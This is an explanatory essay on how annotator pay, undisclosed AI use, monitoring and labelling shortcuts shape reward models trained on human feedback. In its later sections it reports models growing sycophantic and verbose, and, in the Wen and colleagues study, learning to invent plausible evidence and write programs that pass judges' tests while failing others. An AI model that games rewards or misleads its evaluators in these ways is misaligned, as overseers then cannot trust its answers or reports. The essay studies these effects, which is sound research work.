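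A sentinel bonus can make annotators look harder at an AI's suggestions, but that may also not be enough, because they still have to know when to believe them. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Alex Moehring and others of hundreds of professional radiologists. On average, the radiologists did no better with an AI tool than without it, even though the tool outperformed about three-quarters of them. They took the AI's predictions into account but gave them too little weight, and they didn't allow for the fact that they and the AI were often looking at the same evidence. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking trial, by contrast, annotators relied too much on the AI's verdict, even when they could earn a bonus.

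### AI use without permission

Researchers began to measure secret AI use soon after ChatGPT appeared. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. They trained a program to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from those people had written before ChatGPT existed, and estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries. The study covered only 46 summaries, but records of workers' typing supported the result. Workers had written five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the program classified all five as human.

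A larger study followed on Prolific. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated language model use at about 30%. The estimate fell to about 16% when the researchers asked workers directly not to use a language model and made copying harder.

The most recent figures vary far more between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged respondents who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. With the same short survey, they flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. They had no proof of who had used AI, and about 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents had closely related internet addresses, so a few people may have operated many accounts.

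The 8% does not show that AI use on Prolific has fallen since 2023, because the task and detection method were different. The people studied were also survey respondents and casual workers, not the specialists who write answers for AI companies, and no comparable figure exists for the large vendors. But everyone in Xu and Malkin's survey had an approval rating above 98%, so on Mechanical Turk, at least, restricting work to people whose past work had passed review did not keep out AI users.

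None of these studies varied what workers earned for quality, so they can't show whether quality-based pay makes secret AI use more common. It plausibly would, because AI saves workers time and can also improve their grades.

### How AI-written work passes the checks

In the Prolific study, Veselovsky and colleagues measured quality by how many of an abstract's essential keywords a summary kept, a measure that earlier research had found to match people's ratings closely. Summaries that the program classified as AI-written kept 40% of the keywords, and those it classified as human kept 31%. A payer that gave a bonus for keywords would therefore have rewarded the workers who used AI. The AI-written summaries were also much more alike, with a similarity score of 46%, compared with 27% for the human ones. That would matter to a researcher studying how different people summarise the same text,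 but a reviewer reading one summary at a time would not notice it.

Asking workers directly not to use a language model appeared to make human summaries worse, reducing the share of keywords they kept by about 6%. The drop may instead have occurred because the program had misclassified some AI-written summaries as human, and the request removed these from the group. In either case, a payer that judged its instructions by the share of keywords kept would be tempted to drop the request.

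Xu and Malkin found a similar pattern when they asked for opinions on how drone operators should handle people's data. Flagged respondents' answers had a median of 31 words and covered four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the rest. Two raters also found the flagged answers more polished and detailed. But respondents who were not flagged asked nearly three times as often for their data to be deleted. A reviewer with only a few minutes would probably give the longer answers higher grades, although they were a worse guide to what people wanted.

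The same thing can happen with preference data. Suppose an annotator asks a chatbot which of two condolence letters is better and submits its answer. She will probably pass gold questions with obvious answers. If her colleagues use the same chatbot, she will agree with them, and if she sees the pair again, the chatbot will probably make the same choice. A written explanation of the choice can also be long, tidy and accurate. The client wanted to know which letter a person would find kinder, but it has paid for a chatbot's opinion, which it could have bought for much less.

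AI use matters less when the client only wants a correct answer. If a pharmacist drafts a reply with a chatbot and then checks every dose, the client still gets her expertise. But the client usually can't tell this reply from one she submitted unread. Xu and Malkin counted any AI help with a written answer as AI use, because they couldn't distinguish people who used it to tidy their grammar from people who let it answer for them.

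### What monitoring software records

Mercor forbids contractors to use AI for the substance of their work without disclosing it. While they work, a program called Insightful records their time and activity and takes a few screenshots an hour. Mercor can reduce or reverse pay for the affected work, remove contractors from projects or suspend their accounts. According to Mint, Mercor has caught some contractors using AI to do their critiques.

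Insightful's *Minimizing Work Fraud While Hyperscaling*, a marketing page, advertises that the company's software can detect devices that keep a mouse moving, jammed keyboards and patterns of activity that don't look human. The page claims the software saves Mercor up to $9 million a week in fraudulent work, but doesn't explain the calculation. That would be about a third of the at least $28 million a week that Mercor has said it pays contractors. All the page's examples concern whether someone was at the computer, and none covers detecting AI use.

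Screenshots can catch annotators who habitually use AI on the screen they work on. If monitoring software takes six screenshots an hour at random moments, and an annotator has a chatbot open for two minutes of each hour, the chance of catching her is about 18% in any one hour but 98% over 20 hours. Screenshots won't catch her if she photographs the screen and asks a chatbot on her phone.

Typing records are most useful for long written answers, because people usually paste AI text instead of retyping it. Xu and Malkin found the words "Ask ChatGPT" in text that one respondent had pasted and then edited. A preference judgement may take a single click, which looks the same whether the annotator read both replies, asked a chatbot or guessed.

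Blocking copy and paste can make matters worse. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29% of respondents gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. About another 14% of responses had no typing records, which suggests that those respondents had disabled part of the survey's software. AI agents that operate a web browser could also fill in a form without anyone pasting text. Xu and Malkin found no sign of them among their respondents, and the agents they tested often disclosed that they were AI, but they tested only three products.

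Monitoring also creates incentives. Mercor reviews long idle periods while the timer is running, and Insightful offers to point out contractors with unusually low activity. An annotator who spends ten minutes reading a difficult answer without touching the mouse may look idle. If she thinks these records affect her pay or her place on the project, she has a reason to scroll up and down just to look busy.

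### Penalties based on uncertain evidence

Researchers who buy written answers often have to guess whether workers used AI. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. The most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Yet the respondents whom Xu and Malkin flagged had a median time nearly four minutes longer than the others.

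About 39% of the researchers who noticed AI use rejected submissions because of it, and the same share blocked workers. Velutharambath and colleagues think AI use cannot yet be reliably detected in short written answers, so some of these penalties may have fallen on honest workers. Suppose 80 of 1,000 annotators secretly use AI, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 64 people who used AI and 46 who did not, so about 42% of the people flagged are innocent. Honest annotators with a polished style would then have a reason to write less well, to avoid being flagged.

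How much a penalty deters people depends on what they have to lose. Suppose using AI on one answer is worth $45 to an annotator in saved time and a better grade. If being caught would cost her $15,000 in future earnings, as in the earlier example of removal from a project, a 0.3% chance of detection is enough to cancel out the expected gain. If her project is about to end and she has only $300 to lose, the chance has to be 15%.

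The payer can also adapt sentinel tasks by mixing in questions that popular chatbots get wrong and whose answers the payer knows. Annotators who copy a chatbot's answer will fail these questions, but those who check it first can still pass. The payer would have to keep replacing the questions as chatbots improved. It would also have to choose them by the opposite rule from Liu and colleagues, who use the questions that are easiest for a model as their gold questions. The method can't protect judgements of taste, because they have no known right answer.

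## What reaches the trained model

A developer trains a reward model on thousands of labels. In a dataset of that size, some of the annotators' mistakes cancel out and others add up, so the number of wrong labels is a poor guide to the harm they do.

### Guessing and taking shortcuts

Suppose 30% of careful judges would prefer the longer of two replies, and annotators judge carefully 60% of the time. If they guess at random the rest of the time, the longer reply wins 38% of the labels (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5). The labels understate people's preference for the shorter reply but still favour it. If the annotators instead pick the longer reply whenever they don't judge carefully, it wins 58% of the labels (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1), so the labels favour the longer reply.

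If annotators judge only one pair in ten carefully and guess on the rest, the shorter reply still wins 52% of the labels. If they instead pick the longer reply whenever they aren't careful, the longer reply wins most of the labels once they judge fewer than 71% of pairs carefully.

Collecting more labels helps when labellers guess, but when they use the shortcut, it only makes the developer surer of the wrong answer. The developer needs about three times as many labels from these part-time guessers as from careful judges to be equally sure which reply people prefer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Learning still followed the same trend, though less tightly, probably because it takes more comparisons to average out the noise.

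The next table follows the example through training. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model's lead for the longer reply is ln(share / (1 − share)), where share is the proportion of labels the longer reply wins. The last column assumes that the language model at first writes each kind of reply half the time.

| Annotators' behaviour | Labels won by the longer reply | Reward model's lead for the longer reply | Longer replies after training |
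|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 30% | −0.85 | 0.02% |
| Guess on 40% of pairs | 38% | −0.49 | 0.7% |
| Pick the longer reply on 40% of pairs | 58% | +0.32 | 96% |

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model moves away from its original behaviour. If λ is the strength of the penalty, training to the highest possible score multiplies the odds of a longer reply by exp(lead / λ). With λ at 1, the model in the last row would write the longer reply 58% of the time, as often as the labels favour it. The table uses a λ of 0.1, at which the model writes the longer reply nearly every time, although only a modest majority of the labels favour it.

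*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this mechanism for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), whether training makes the model more or less sycophantic depends on the replies it already writes. If the reward model gives the agreeable ones higher scores on average, training makes them more common.

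Some consistent errors do little harm. If an annotator always rates her preferences one step too strong on a scale, her labels still show which reply she prefers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats this kind of shift as a milder problem than random labels. Errors are dangerous when they correlate with a feature the model can learn to produce, such as length.

### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how a preference for length passes from labels into models. They trained small language models on each of three sets of preference data: human judgements of answers to general questions, readers' votes on a technical question site, and synthetic pairs. A language model wrote both replies in each synthetic pair, with instructions that made one more helpful.

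| | Human judgements | Readers' votes | Synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer reply was the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens (pieces of words) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Singhal and colleagues found that a reward model depended heavily on length even though the human judgements it was trained on favoured longer replies only slightly. Always choosing the longer reply would have matched 55.7% of those judgements, and the trained reward model matched only 61.5%. Reward models learned little from most pairs of replies, and their confident predictions tended to favour the longer reply, including most of those that were wrong.

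The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored replies by how close they came to a target length. On the three sets, models trained this way beat their starting versions in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons, against 58%, 58% and 63% with ordinary reward models. The judges were AI systems imitating people, and they may also have favoured long replies. But that bias can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight replies from the original model did much worse on two of the three sets.

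### Confident wording

An annotator may not notice that a reply's tone is affecting her, whereas length is easy to count. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer cautiously or authoritatively, or gave them no instruction about tone. Annotators on Prolific, who could not see the instructions, marked errors in the replies. The researchers also checked a sample themselves.

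| Instruction to the model | Replies in which annotators saw a factual error | Replies in which the researchers saw one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors about twice as often in authoritative replies as in cautious ones, but the annotators found them less than a third as often. The researchers' figures are rough because they sampled only about 60 replies of each kind and knew what they were testing.

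These annotators earned a fixed 60 pence for each pair of replies. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical annotator spent less than three minutes checking two replies for seven kinds of error. Annotators were told to look facts up, but the fixed pay per pair gave them a reason not to. The task also contained two clearly marked attention checks, and anyone who failed them risked rejection.

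Such checks would not have caught the problem. More than 97% of the time, annotators in an earlier part of the study gave a lower rating to a planted reply that belonged to a different question. They were paying attention, but they missed most of the factual errors. A vendor whose gold questions were that obvious would have paid nearly all of these annotators a bonus.

Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a reply sounded and how highly people rated it, although better replies may simply sound more assertive. Their evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive is preliminary. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than a model from Cohere when both had the same quality rating, but the two models differed in many other ways.

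### Answers that persuade

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on feedback makes wrong answers harder to spot. In a reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question from QuALITY and argued for its choice. In a programming task, another model wrote short programs.

The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One had learned from the public's choices on a website for comparing chatbots, and the other from people who had no time limit when judging arguments about the same kind of question. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated the simple tests people wrote when they checked programs.

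Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each answer from the reading model, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an answer or program came from before or after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in answers judges accepted | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers judges accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
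| Reading, public's choices | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. After training, the reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled programs that passed the judges' tests but failed others.

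The judges' pay depended on quality, with freelancers earning $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. They used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, so their additional mistakes probably came from the answers rather than from laziness. Most people would need around 15 minutes to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and a bonus could not give the judges more time.

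The students' pay also depended on their stated confidence. They earned $9 for a correct verdict if they claimed certainty, $4 if they claimed 75% confidence and $2 for saying they were unsure. A wrong verdict earned $1 if they claimed certainty and $2 at 75%. A student with no idea whether a program worked could therefore expect $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by admitting to being unsure. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence figures as real probabilities. A developer who used those figures as training data would be training the model on overconfident judgements.

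Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the study when they examined its code. The software cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the reading questions were impossible to answer from the text, and the reward models did not see the stories at all. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could judge only whether an argument sounded good.

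Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes, using the reward model based on the public's choices. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human judging or rerun the other two setups. The programming task had a milder form of this fault, since the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

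Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can reward models for misleading people, but think the original study probably exaggerated the effect. Their result also bears on observability, because once the reward model had access to the story, training could reward correct answers as well as convincing ones.

### Corrections during training

Developers can correct for random errors if they know how common they are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one such method, Robust DPO, a version of direct preference optimisation. It assumes that each label has the same chance ε of coming out reversed, and adjusts the training objective to cancel the effect on average. Applied to the share of labels that a reply wins, the correction is

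corrected share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

In the opening example, guessing on 40% of pairs has the same effect as reversing 20% of careful labels. The correction recovers the true figure of 30% from the observed 38%, since (0.38 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.3. But if the annotators had picked the longer reply instead of guessing, the same correction would turn 58% into 63% and make the error worse. It also fails when ε reaches one half, because the labels then contain no information.

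Real errors are rarely spread so evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Annotators may also take more shortcuts on those prompts, because reading them carefully takes longest. A correction based on the average error rate would then be too strong for easy pairs and too weak for hard ones.

A developer has to know what a shortcut is to correct for it. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until, at each difference in length, the longer reply won as often as the shorter one. This worked well for the readers' votes. The trained model's replies shrank from 257 tokens to 148, and the simulated judges preferred them to the ordinary model's in 57% of comparisons. With the human judgements, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On the synthetic pairs,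 the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. None of the corrections they tried, to the data or to the training, worked on all three datasets.

Less obvious features need more elaborate tests. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studies several biases in preference models, including biases toward jargon and vagueness. To test for vagueness, the paper uses a language model to rewrite a reply so that it covers many topics without detail, then to rewrite that version with concrete detail at about the same length. If a preference model scores the vague version higher, length can't be the reason. A developer could add such pairs to the training data with the concrete version marked as better.

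*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes changing the training itself so that the language model doesn't agree with users more often than it did before, but otherwise ends up as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce. The developer must be able to measure agreement and accept that the limit also applies when the user is right.

Another approach is to have trusted judges relabel a sample. If annotators chose the longer reply in 58% of the sampled pairs and the judges did so in 30%, the developer can estimate a bias of 28 percentage points towards longer replies and subtract it from the rest of the data. *ABC-Align* (2026) deals with a related problem, preference labels from a biased AI teacher. Its synthetic test varies the teacher's bias separately from annotators' random noise, which matters because a method may handle one but not the other.

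### Votes, filters and better judges

Quality control before training may well remove much of the harm. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues found that individual annotators were right 75.1% of the time across all 1,918 sentences, and a majority vote raised this to 80.6%. They then used the AI fact-checker's verdict where its confidence was high, and people's majority vote on the other 280 sentences. This raised accuracy to 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone, and to 91.3% when the people could also see the evidence the AI had found.

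Only about 15% of the sentences needed human judgement under this arrangement. A buyer could spend the savings on more time or specialists for those sentences. Paying well for careful work on a few hundred hard items may be more practical than monitoring the work on thousands of easy ones.

Whether voting helps depends on the kind of error, though. In the opening example, suppose five annotators label each pair and the majority decides. If they guess when they are careless, the longer reply's share falls from 38% to 28%, close to the careful judges' 30%. If they pick the longer reply instead, its share rises from 58% to 65%.

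Filtering annotators by agreement can fail in the same way as paying them for it. Suppose 60% of annotators are always careful and the rest always pick the longer reply. A careful annotator will agree with a randomly chosen colleague on about 47% of pairs, and a careless one on 58%. A vendor that dropped people for low agreement would lose its careful annotators first.

Automatic checks avoid this where they are available. Wen and colleagues also rewarded models for true correctness, using the answer key for reading questions and the full set of tests for programs. Accuracy improved, and the judges' tendency to accept wrong answers rose much less than under the flawed rewards. The general training method alone was therefore not enough to make the models so misleading. Developers can use such rewards for code and for questions with known answers, but not for matters of taste.

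### Whether pay is the cause

None of this evidence shows that quality-based pay caused the models' biases. Longer replies won more often in readers' unpaid votes than in the human judgements, and more often still in synthetic pairs that no person had judged. Confident wording misled annotators who earned a fixed sum per pair. People may also have good reason to prefer longer answers, which often contain more information.

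These comparisons can't rule out an effect of pay either, because the datasets differ in their questions, answers and annotators. Quality-based pay could strengthen an existing bias if a reviewer rewards confident wording, or weaken it if annotators earn a bonus for finding factual errors in confident replies. Hosking and colleagues suggest trained and "incentivized" annotators as a partial remedy for the problems they found.

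There appears to be no published experiment that varies annotators' pay, trains a model on each group's labels and compares the results. The available evidence covers separate steps between pay and the trained model. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), an accuracy bonus raised label accuracy slightly, from 78.2% to 80.1%. Clear rules added 13 points compared with looser standards. Singhal and colleagues' work is good evidence that reward models learn from labels to reward length and that training then lengthens replies. The evidence on persuasiveness is weaker because Wen and colleagues' study has faults.

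The least understood step is how pay changes which replies annotators' mistakes favour. Most experiments on bonuses report only how many answers were right. Two groups could each be right 80% of the time, one with scattered mistakes and the other with mistakes that nearly all favour the longer reply, and the models trained on their labels would turn out very differently. Researchers who already have data from such experiments could check for a bias towards longer replies by recording which reply was longer in each pair that annotators got wrong.

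A finished model reflects many annotators' work, as Liu and colleagues note, so an experiment on pay would have to compare groups of annotators. Researchers could give the same pairs of replies to three groups, one paid a flat rate, one offered a bonus based on gold questions and one offered a bonus based on reviewers' grades, then train a separate reward model on each group's labels. About 4,300 independent labels per group would usually be enough to detect a three-percentage-point difference in how often annotators choose the longer reply. At the 30 pence per pair that Hosking and colleagues paid for overall ratings, those labels would cost about £1,300 per group before bonuses. A set as large as the 19,600 human comparisons that Singhal and colleagues used to train a reward model would cost about £5,900.
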